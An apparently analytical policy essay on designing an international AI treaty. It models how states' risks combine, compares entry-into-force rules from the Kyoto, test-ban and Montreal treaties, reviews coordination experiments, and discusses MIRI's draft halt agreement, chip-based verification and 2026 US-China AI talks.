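| Risk function | Nobody joins | B and C join | Only A joins | A and B join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Independent risks | 18.8% | 10% | 9.8% | 4% |
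| Worst performer | 10% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Threshold at 45 units | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Threshold at 60 units | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leader-determined | 7.6% | 10% | 5.2% | 4% |
| Simple race model | 66.7% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

If the states' risks are summed, a treaty between B and C halves the total. If the risk depends only on the worst performer, the treaty has no effect, because that state is A. The treaty also has no effect if the threshold for catastrophe is 45 units, since A contributes 50 on its own, but it removes the danger if the threshold is 60. If the risk depends on which state reaches advanced AI first, the treaty makes the world less safe, because A is the most reckless of the three and neither B nor C can now get there before it.

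The last row uses the 2013 race model with μ = e = 1, in which one remaining team takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. Negotiators should not rely on that result alone. The model assumes that a developer who takes every precaution can't cause a disaster, so it leaves out the mistakes behind A's own risk of 10%. It also treats A as a single team, although A's own companies might keep racing each other. Even a single team would relax only if it believed that its rivals had stopped. The earlier example, in which each active rival added one point of risk, is more plausible, and its total falls from 26% to 10% because the pressure disappears and A's own risk remains.

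### Which members matter under each function

When risk is additive, no single state is essential to the treaty, because a state that stays out leaves only its own contribution to the risk in place. The treaty should therefore seek broad membership, but it can start with whichever large contributors are willing to join. States A and B together account for 80% of the total risk.

If the leading states determine the risk, a treaty needs them first, and what they promise matters as much as whether they join. A leader that is more careful than its rivals can raise the risk by stopping alone, as A did when it left the race. The leaders should therefore either stop together or promise to take more care instead of stopping.

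Under the worst-performer function, total risk equals the risk from the riskiest state outside the treaty. With only C outside, total risk is 4% today. But in the earlier example, C's risk rose to 40% once it had the dangerous capability, so a treaty that can safely leave C out now could become inadequate within a year or two. The treaty needs to cover nearly all states, or at least nearly all of those that could soon have the capability.

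If the risk depends on a threshold, the treaty needs enough members to keep the outsiders' combined activity below it. With a threshold of 45 units, A and either B or C are enough. The third state then adds nothing by joining, so B and C would each prefer the other to join first.

A treaty may also need states that create no risk themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so even if it had no AI programme, the Netherlands could help keep chips from a state that refused to join.

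### Three rules for bringing a treaty into force

Most large treaties become binding only after enough states have ratified them, so that the first members don't bear the costs alone. Three well-known treaties defined "enough" in different ways:

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Risk function that the rule suits |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Sum |
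| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors | Worst performer |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals | Sum, and worst performer if trade measures bring in everyone |

A minimum share of emissions is a natural condition for a treaty on an additive harm to take effect, since the share measures how much of the problem the members can remove. But this condition can give one state great bargaining power. The United States, with 36.1% of the emissions that counted toward the Kyoto Protocol's threshold, rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia had 17.4%, and everyone else together had only 46.5%, less than the required share, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Before ratifying in 2004, Russia obtained more generous credit for its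 forests and the European Union's support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and global emissions kept growing, partly because neither the United States nor China had a binding limit.

An AI treaty could use computing power in the same way. In the three-state example, a rule requiring 75% of activity would give A and B each a veto. A rule requiring 50% would let A start the treaty alone, or let B and C start it without A. If the leading state determines the total risk, a treaty between only B and C would increase it.

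The test-ban treaty names 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect, because a single tester could tempt others to resume. Any one of the 44 can therefore block it. Even if each had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only 10.5%. The treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet most of the treaty's monitoring network is running, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. This suggests that a treaty can influence states before it binds them, although many of them had other reasons not to test.

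The Montreal Protocol has the best record. It entered into force in 1989, and every member of the United Nations had ratified it by 2009. Members stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so each new member made staying out more expensive for the rest. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. Production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. But full membership did not guarantee compliance. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, and scientists used air measurements to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions later fell.

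For AI, the closest equivalent would be refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders or rent them computing power. This works only while members control the supply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under American export licences. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the sooner members threatened to withhold chips, the stronger the threat would be.

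### What happens when groups try to cooperate

Laboratory games can test whether people reach the outcome that a risk function requires. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil did this for the weakest-link rule in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, in which each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's earnings in cents were

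60 + 20 × (lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30, the most possible, if everybody chose 7, and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents. Players had a reason to choose a low number only if they expected somebody else to choose one. But by the last round the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, and about 70% of the players chose it. Most pairs who stayed together learned to choose 7.

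Group size matters because one player who doubts the others can make the whole group fail. If each player independently has a 90% chance of choosing 7, a pair succeeds 81% of the time and a group of 15 only 21%. This problem is most severe for a treaty on worst-performer risk, because the treaty needs many members and each has little reason to be careful unless all the others are. Regular inspections would help by showing every state that the others had kept to the standard, whereas the players had to choose without knowing what the others would do.

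Milinski and colleagues tested a threshold in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, all six lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. There were ten groups for each version:

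| Chance of losing everything | Expected earnings from paying nothing if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, so paying was a bad bargain when the chance of loss was 10% and made no difference on average at 50%. The first row is worrying because half of the groups failed even though success would have left each student five times as well off. Governments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% differ somewhat from the students in the last row, because a catastrophe would cost them far more than they saved by doing nothing. But they could still disagree about who should pay.

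*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe, sometimes without knowing how much was enough. Each group had ten players, who could each contribute up to 20 chips. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges. When they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, they contributed far less, and a catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

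The incentives explain why. In a group that has contributed exactly 150 chips, a player who had kept back one €1 chip would have saved 95 cents and lost €15. If the threshold is uncertain, the same chip lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player. With the 5-cent payment, a €1 chip returns 20 cents to the player who contributes it and €2 to the whole group. An even spread of uncertainty also made threshold risk additive for A, B and C. That makes shares easier to compute but gives each state more reason to leave the work to others.

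Nobody knows where a threshold for AI would lie, which makes a treaty that depends on voluntary restraint less likely to work. An entry-into-force rule can partly make up for this by creating a threshold that everyone knows. If the treaty starts only when a certain set of states has joined, each of them has to compare the whole treaty with no treaty, rather than consider only its own cut. But a state whose membership is required can demand concessions for joining, as Russia did over Kyoto.

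### How a few members can tip the rest

Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which persuading or paying a few important participants may be enough to get all of them to act. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, so screening is worth less to an airline if the others don't do it. If a few important airlines begin to screen, it may become worthwhile for the next one, and then for all the rest.

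How well this works for AI depends on how the states' risks combine. If they add, B gains 6 points from removing its own risk whether or not A joins, so A's membership gives B no extra reason to join. If the risks are independent, B gains 5.2 points while A's programme is running and 5.8 once A has removed its risk. A's joining would then persuade B only if B valued what it gave up by removing its risk at between 5.2 and 5.8 points.

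Tipping is much stronger under the worst-performer function. Suppose that removing its own risk costs each state as much as it would lose from 3 points of risk. A has reason to act first, because the total falls from 10% to 6%. B would then gain only 2 points by acting, since C's 4% would remain, and C would gain nothing while B's risk remained. Neither has reason to act unless somebody makes up the one-point difference for B. If a common fund does so, B acts and the total falls to 4%. C can then gain the full 4 points by removing its own risk, so a modest payment to B brings in C as well.

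If the threshold is 45 units, B and C both want one more member once A has joined, but each may wait for the other to join. If it is 60 units, A's membership removes the danger, so B and C have no reason to join. Recruiting A first may therefore bring in B and C or make them less likely to join, depending on the threshold.

### A draft treaty led by two powers

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research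 on better algorithms. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

The proposal treats holdouts roughly as the worst-performer function does. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country, though they expect the United States and China to attract nearly all the others. The coalition could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a state still refused to join, the coalition could impose export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt that state's development of superintelligence.

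A rough calculation shows why they would go so far. An H100 working at half its maximum speed performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a low-precision format. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the limit, but a holdout with 1,000 would need less than twelve days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments could afford. Passing the limit would not in itself be dangerous, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations. But better algorithms would produce more capable models from the same number of calculations, so the world could tolerate fewer holdouts every year.

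Disrupting a holdout's programme is also a weaker remedy than it sounds. A coalition that used sabotage or an air strike would risk the kind of war over data centres that an AI race might cause, especially if the holdout had nuclear weapons. Either is easier to imagine against a small state than against Russia.

A state that joined late would raise different problems. It might bring chips that nobody had tracked and researchers who had spent the intervening years improving algorithms. It could also demand a say in running the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI. This gives an ambitious state a reason to build up its AI programme before joining. The treaty could reduce that incentive by fixing the conditions for a seat at the start and counting only the power and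 leverage a state had on that date.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They think the limits would work if states adopted them now, but that advances in AI could make them less effective. The draft agreement is therefore most useful for describing how much coverage a halt would need if the worst-performing state determines the risk.

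### Trading technology for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of a race more reliably by sharing technology than by paying it. The laggard refuses a promise of regular payments because it can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems. The laggard's knowledge grows along with the leader's, so it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. This bargain can hold even if neither side can perfectly observe the other's compliance.

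Whether a bargain is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When the immediate benefits of AI and the reward for winning are both high, the laggard has to be close enough to threaten the leader, because a leader that is far ahead has no need to offer anything. The gap can also be too small, presumably because a laggard that might well win has little reason to give up. When the immediate benefits are low, a leader can persuade a laggard to give up if the laggard is far enough behind.

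The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar trade, offering help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up weapons. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this restraint partly to the civilian help and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. They acknowledge that the help may also have spread weapons technology.

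The two-state model doesn't cover the case where A shares technology with B but a third state, C, refuses any deal. If C is far behind, A and B could still slow down for a while. If C is close, A and B would have to hurry or make C an offer too, and C would learn faster if B leaked what A had shared. A state that saw B rewarded for restraint might also start a programme to be rewarded for ending it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarded against this with a fixed date. Only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could join as nuclear powers, and all other states had to renounce nuclear weapons to get the benefits.

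### Guarantees built into chips

Both of these bargains depend on knowing how other states use their computers. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to produce claims about the chip's use that other states could verify. In one type of agreement, states would use these claims to detect and punish violations. In another, the processors would enforce the agreed rules directly.

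Aarne and Petrie argue that such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though their model simplifies each state's choice to two actions. A basic condition for stability is easy to write down. Let d be the chance of catching a cheat, G what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and P what it loses if somebody does. A state does better by complying if

d × P > (1 − d) × G

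Verification raises d. Rules enforced by the chip also lower G, because a cheat first has to break the hardware.

The value of d depends on how much cheating the state needs to do. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. A producer that had tampered with 1,000 devices would then have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage, and the condition would hold as long as the gain was less than 1.7 times the penalty. With only 100 tampered devices, the chance falls to 9.5%, and the penalty would have to be more than nine times the gain. Training a forbidden model would take many devices, but stealing a model might take only one. Other layers of inspection would have to stop cheating that needs few devices.

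A holdout could avoid the system by making or stockpiling ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie expect most policy goals to need some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide are following the rules, though they think the system could tolerate small amounts of unregistered computing power. Members could look for hidden stockpiles using a register of chip factories and data centres, with support from their intelligence agencies. If they found a large one, they would need sanctions or a right to loosen their own rules in response, because the processors on their own chips would give them no control over it.

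A country that joined the treaty late would have to trust processors that others had designed. As one solution, Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs supply overlapping parts, so that each bloc's parts would block any secret weakness in the other's. A third country could then trust the device unless it thought the blocs were working together. It would still have to register or retire its old chips, which would cost more the longer it waited.

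### Where talks between the United States and China stand

None of these proposals is close to adoption, but the two countries they all depend on, China and the United States, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

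Bessent, who leads the American side, described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

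President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two leaders still disagree over chips and are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan.

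So far the talks concern information, and neither side has publicly offered to limit its development. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China was near enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a close laggard can make a bargain possible or impossible, so China's closeness alone does not rule one out. A modest next step would be an agreement on minimum tests before release. The commentator Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would fit the case for a common safety floor without requiring either country to give up its position in the race.

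### A small club or a universal treaty

Two states can agree more easily than 190. If each state independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, a treaty that needs two ratifications has a 90% chance of entering into force, compared with 10.5% for one that needs all 44 states on a list. Scher and colleagues also want few states to be able to veto changes, so that the coalition can respond quickly as the technology develops. A small group of states would also cover most of today's risk of losing control of a frontier system, because the companies that can build one are concentrated in the United States and China.

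A club of two governments would soon stop covering every state with the relevant AI capabilities, because those capabilities spread within months. The risk of misuse depends on the least careful state that has them, so the two governments would need the cooperation of states that had no part in writing the rules.

Those states could object that a catastrophe would kill their citizens too, although they had done little to cause it and had no vote on how much risk to accept. The objection already has some basis, since a United Nations advisory body on AI found in 2024 that seven countries took part in all seven of the international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for over half a century because the treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. An AI treaty that let two countries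 keep the most powerful systems while forbidding others to build them would invite the same complaint.

Defenders of a club can reply that excluded states already face the danger without a vote, and that a pause between the leaders would make those states safer. This is a good argument for letting the leaders begin without waiting for everyone, but a weaker one for letting them keep control. The leaders could use safety rules to protect their own industries, and outsiders would have less reason to obey the rules or report what they saw.

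The most promising order seems to be the United States and China first, then the states that supply the chips. The treaty could enter into force once the United States and China have joined and its members hold a set share of the world's computing power, without naming other states whose refusal could block it. Other states should be able to join at any time on terms fixed in advance, and should get access to permitted AI services and help with security. Members should deny advanced chips to states that stay out. To answer the legitimacy objection, states without AI programmes would need some real power from the beginning, such as seats on the body that oversees inspections and a vote on raising the limits. The United States and China could keep the right to tighten the rules quickly in an emergency, as long as they needed the other members' consent to loosen them.
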